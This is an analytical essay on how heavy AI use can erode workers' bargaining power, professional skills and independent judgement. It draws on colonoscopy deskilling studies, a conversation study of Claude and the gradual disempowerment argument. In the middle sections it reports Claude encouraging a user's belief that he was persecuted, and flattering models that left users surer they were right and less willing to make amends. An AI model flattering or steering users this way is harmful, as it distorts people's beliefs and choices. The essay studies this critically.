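Heavy use of AI can take away workers' bargaining power, because a union can bargain only while an employer needs its members' work. It can also take away the independent judgement people need to question AI systems. For example, a citizens' panel can question a fraud-detection tool only if its members can think about a case without it. People can also lose the skills they would need to do a job themselves again.

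Handing work to a machine is often harmless or even beneficial. A caseworker who lets software add up payslips will get slower at arithmetic, but she gains if she spends the saved hour phoning households. She loses something important only if she can no longer tell when a total is absurd. A claimant who asks a chatbot which form to use has delegated a search, but if she drops her claim because it says she does not deserve the benefit, she has given up a judgement that was hers to make. A caseworker who retires can no longer bargain by withholding her work, but she can enforce her right to a pension in court. In the harmless cases, people keep their own aims and can change the arrangement when it stops serving them.

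### What doctors can still do without the software

The best-known evidence on lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to examine the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In a 2025 study, Budzyń and colleagues compared how well 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed without the software in the three months before and after the centres introduced it.

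*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, reports that the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 unassisted examinations (28.4%) before they began using AI, and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. The 95% confidence interval for this drop of 6 percentage points runs from 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation, but the real drop could be small.

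The study did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, so other changes between the two periods, such as the season, the mix of patients or a heavier workload, may have lowered detection. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. The study's researchers were more confident. They told The Hospitalist that the drop appeared in several centres and among most of the doctors, each of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They also found a bigger drop in centres that had started with higher detection rates. That may mean that good doctors had more skill to lose, but it would also be expected if those centres' rates had been high by chance in the three months beforehand.

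A Norwegian trial was better designed for this question, because the doctors used AI for a while and then had to stop. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations and counted how often a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
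|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The experienced doctors' detection rates hardly changed. The inexperienced doctors found more with AI, but the part of this gain that they apparently kept afterwards disappears once the researchers account for which doctor did each examination. The three inexperienced doctors with the lowest detection rates at the start did only 14 to 25 examinations each after they stopped using the software, so the group's final rate comes mostly from colleagues who had found more all along. Pedersen and colleagues therefore found no lasting improvement or harm.

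The two studies conflict less than their headline results suggest. The Norwegian results for experienced doctors are hard to reconcile with a loss of skill as large as the Polish estimate, but they are consistent with a smaller one. The studies also measured different outcomes, and the Norwegian doctors had agreed to take part and knew their results were being recorded. On current evidence, a few months of using AI might reduce an expert's skill somewhat, but the effect of ten years of use is unknown.

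Beginners, by contrast, may never acquire the skill at all. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran an experiment with nearly a thousand high-school pupils in Turkey, some of whom practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot. Those pupils solved 48% more practice problems than pupils without a chatbot, but did 17% worse in an exam where neither group could use one. A version that gave hints instead of answers helped even more during practice, and its users did about as well in the exam as pupils who had practised without a chatbot. How people use the tool seems to matter a great deal, which is encouraging for people who design training but less so for employers who measure only output.

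### Judgement in private conversations

Automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's output, can lead people to miss errors they could have caught. People can also let AI decide questions whose answers can't be looked up, such as whether to forgive a brother. Mrinank Sharma of Anthropic and three co-authors tried to measure this in *Who's in Charge?*, published in January 2026. They analysed about 1.5 million conversations between Claude and its consumer users from one week in December 2025.

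A study of conversations with Claude looked for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation would leave people with a distorted picture of reality or value judgements that were not really their own, or lead them to act against their values. The risk of distorted beliefs was severe in about 1 conversation in 1,300. The risk was severe for value judgements in about 1 in 2,100 and for actions in about 1 in 6,000. Milder risks were much more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 for each kind. In some severe cases, Claude encouraged a user's belief that others were persecuting him. In others, it wrote a whole message to a partner, which the user apparently sent word for word.

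These rates are low, but at the first rate, a service with ten million conversations a day would have about 7,700 with a severe risk of distorted beliefs. Users also tended to rate the risky conversations more highly than others, so training models on users' approval could make such conversations more common.

Anthropic was studying its own product, so it has an interest in low numbers, though it did publish unflattering ones. Claude classified the conversations, and because they are private, outsiders cannot repeat the work. The cases are also only "potential" ones, since the researchers usually could not see what people did afterwards. For example, a user who asks for a finished message may know exactly what she wants to tell her partner and just be bad at writing.

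Independent experiments partly support this concern. In a 2025 study, Myra Cheng of Stanford University and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. They then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants. Those who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering AI became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends, yet they rated its answers as better. Because the flattering version was assigned at random, the flattery probably caused the difference. But the experiments measured effects soon after the conversations, and people also take bad advice from friends who flatter them.

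### The gradual disempowerment argument

Someone can keep all her skills and her own opinions and still lose influence because nobody needs her any more. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that this could happen to most of humanity without any AI system seizing power. Two of the six, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, later worked on Anthropic's study of conversations. The argument runs roughly like this:

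1. Markets, states and culture have served people partly because they needed people's work, taxes and cooperation.
2. AI reduces that need.
3. Each replacement of a person makes sense to whoever decides on it.
4. Changes in one of these systems weaken people's hold on the others.
5. Humanity could therefore lose the power to direct resources or influence events, perhaps for good, without anyone having chosen that result.

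The economy is the easiest case to follow. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American output, and for more than a century about 60% of output has gone to pay for labour. People can buy things because they earn wages, and they earn wages because other people want what they make. If AI does the work, workers stop getting that money unless somebody redirects it to them.

States need taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, which gives governments a reason to listen to citizens. Kulveit and colleagues point to countries that live on oil revenue, where governments often have less reason to do so. AI could have a similar effect. If a government collects 100 billion a year, 80 billion of it from taxes on wages and workers' spending, a general strike threatens 80% of its income. If AI companies then grow until the government collects 200 billion, only 20 billion of it from workers, a strike threatens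 10%. The government could share the extra money generously and still have much less to fear from a strike. Replacing soldiers and officials with software that reliably follows instructions would also remove people who can refuse an order.

Culture has similarly depended on people, since a belief that ruined everyone who held it tended to die out with them. If AI systems write, select and pass on much of what people read, a harmful idea could keep spreading even with few human believers.

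Individual decisions to rely on AI are easy to defend. A firm replaces its clerks with AI because its rivals have done so. A ministry uses AI to make decisions faster. A lonely man turns to an AI companion because he finds it more patient than his neighbours. Young people stop training for work they expect AI to take over, which makes AI more likely to take it over. None of this requires an AI system to disobey anyone, so making each system follow its instructions wouldn't stop human agency from weakening.

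Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between a relative and an absolute loss of human economic power. In a relative loss, people grow richer but decide less and less of what the economy does. In an absolute loss, they can no longer afford land, energy or even food, because AI-run businesses outbid them. The relative loss is much easier to imagine but also easier to miss, since most of the usual statistics would look excellent.

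### Law, ownership and votes

The claim that institutions serve people because they need them is only partly true. Slave owners needed their slaves' work but did not serve them. Being needed gives people leverage only if they can refuse to work. Many countries also spend heavily on pensioners, whose labour nobody needs. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners vote, and that their working children would object if the payments stopped. That is a fair answer, but it means the argument credits economic need with some effects that come from law, votes and family ties.

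Norway became rich from oil and stayed a generous democracy, but it already had strong institutions when it found the oil in 1969. Having such institutions first may therefore matter more than where the money comes from, which would favour settling people's rights to AI's profits before governments depend on those profits.

It is uncertain whether AI will reduce the need for people to that extent. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. After the past year, this assumption looks fairly safe for what AI systems can do, but less so for how fast hospitals and ministries reorganise around them. People may also keep preferring a human nurse or judge even when a machine is cheaper. Slow adoption gives societies more time to respond, but it doesn't reverse the trend.

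Ownership could replace wages as a source of income and influence. Since 1982 Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil money, whether or not they work. But in 2016 the governor cut the payment roughly in half, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. Kulveit and colleagues warn that when the state distributes the wealth, people have to rely on the state, which gives it power over them. Shares that people own outright would be harder to take away than a yearly payment, though owners would still need courts to protect them. Alaskans could still vote, and in 2018 they elected a governor who had promised a full dividend.

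Voters can act before the dependence is complete, as they did on data centres in 2026, but they may not get a clear warning. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise while AI takes over the first tasks and collapse shortly before it takes over the last. Voters who judge by their pay would therefore see the least reason to act early on, when acting is easiest. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking other measures, such as the share of large companies' decisions that AI mostly makes. A legislature could go further and decide now what it will do if labour's share of national income falls from 60% to, say, 50%.

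Most of the argument still holds as an account of incentives. Its case for a permanent loss is much weaker, because every one of these protections would have to fail before people noticed. Because markets, states and culture are linked, the protections are more likely to fail together than if they were independent, but nobody has shown how much more likely.

AI can also let people do things they couldn't do before. A claimant who has never written a formal letter can contest a fraud finding with a chatbot's help. She gains real agency even if she never learns to write such a letter herself, just as a person who needs glasses to read can still read. But like the inexperienced doctors in Norway, she may do better only while she has the tool. So it matters who can withdraw it and whether the department she is challenging has a better one.

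### How specialists rank the risk

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 specialists to compare 24 risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. Over three rounds in late 2025, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for each risk they knew about. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses by 2030.

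Loss of human agency was one of the 24 risks, defined to include delegating key decisions to AI and becoming "cognitively enfeebled". It was not among the five risks with the highest expected severity or the five that most experts named as a top concern. Power centralisation, which is closer to the loss of bargaining power, was in both groups. It ranked fourth for severity, and experts put the chance of it causing a catastrophe at 18% on average if companies and governments carry on as they are. The order of the top five means little, though, because the first risk scored 3.49 out of 5 and the fifth scored 3.44.

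Overreliance on AI came 8th among top concerns but only 20th for severity. This may be partly because experts rated severity across ten kinds of harm, including deaths, financial losses and breaches of privacy, but not loss of skill or judgement. A doctor's declining ability to find cancers would not count, though a missed cancer would. The five-year limit also makes harms that develop slowly look less severe. One panellist chose loss of agency as a top concern because it would be "highly neglected" over those five years, even though the best chances to prevent the worst outcomes might fall within that period.

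A ranking like this shows what informed people fear and can help a government decide what to investigate first, but it doesn't measure how likely a disaster is. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their panellists were not trained forecasters, that worried experts may have been keener to take part, and that gradual social change was probably harder to rate than an attack. The study is also not an independent test of the gradual disempowerment argument, since Saeri and colleagues cite that argument to explain why concentrated power might persist. A low rank for overreliance is therefore weak evidence that it is harmless, and a high rank for power centralisation does little to support the argument.

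### The benefits office after five years

An office can come to depend on an AI tool without anyone deciding that it should. When the invented city bought its fraud tool, 12 caseworkers knew how to check a claim from scratch. Suppose a fifth of them leave every year, and their replacements learn to start from the tool's score instead. After five years, about four of the 12 are left. If checking a claim by hand takes half an hour, and the city must check each of its 10,000 households once a year, it needs 5,000 hours of work. A caseworker has perhaps 1,500 hours a year for this, so the city needs 3.3 of them, and four are just enough. A year later about three are left, and the office can no longer do its work without the tool.

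The head of department, Maria Jensen, could still switch the tool off, but her yearly drill would show only that the switch works, not whether anybody could do the job without the tool. To find out, she could have staff run the office without scores for a week, or test them on 60 old files with known answers. She would learn more if she had given the same test before the office adopted the tool, because otherwise she can't tell a lost skill from one the office never had.

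Staff could maintain the skill in fairly little time. Checking one claim in ten by hand would take them 500 hours a year, a third of one caseworker's time. Recruits would learn the work, and the city would have 1,000 hand-checked files a year to compare with the tool's scores. The checks would slightly reduce the tool's savings, so a department under pressure might cancel them first.

Judgement is harder to test. The remaining caseworkers may check a claim correctly and still have learned from the tool what looks suspicious. After five years of meetings about the threshold, they may not think to ask whether the city should screen for fraud at all. Jensen could ask them and some of the claimants how they would spend the tool's budget if the tool didn't exist.

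The caseworkers have also lost bargaining power. In the first year they could have stopped payments by walking out, so the city had to take their union seriously when it asked for six minutes per file. Now the tool and a few managers could keep most payments going during a walkout. The households never had work to withhold, but they used to benefit from caseworkers who could refuse to sign a suspension they thought was wrong. The households still have the rule their association won, that no household loses a payment before a person has heard its side. The rule protects them only if the city employs someone who can listen to a claimant and judge, without the score, whether she is right.
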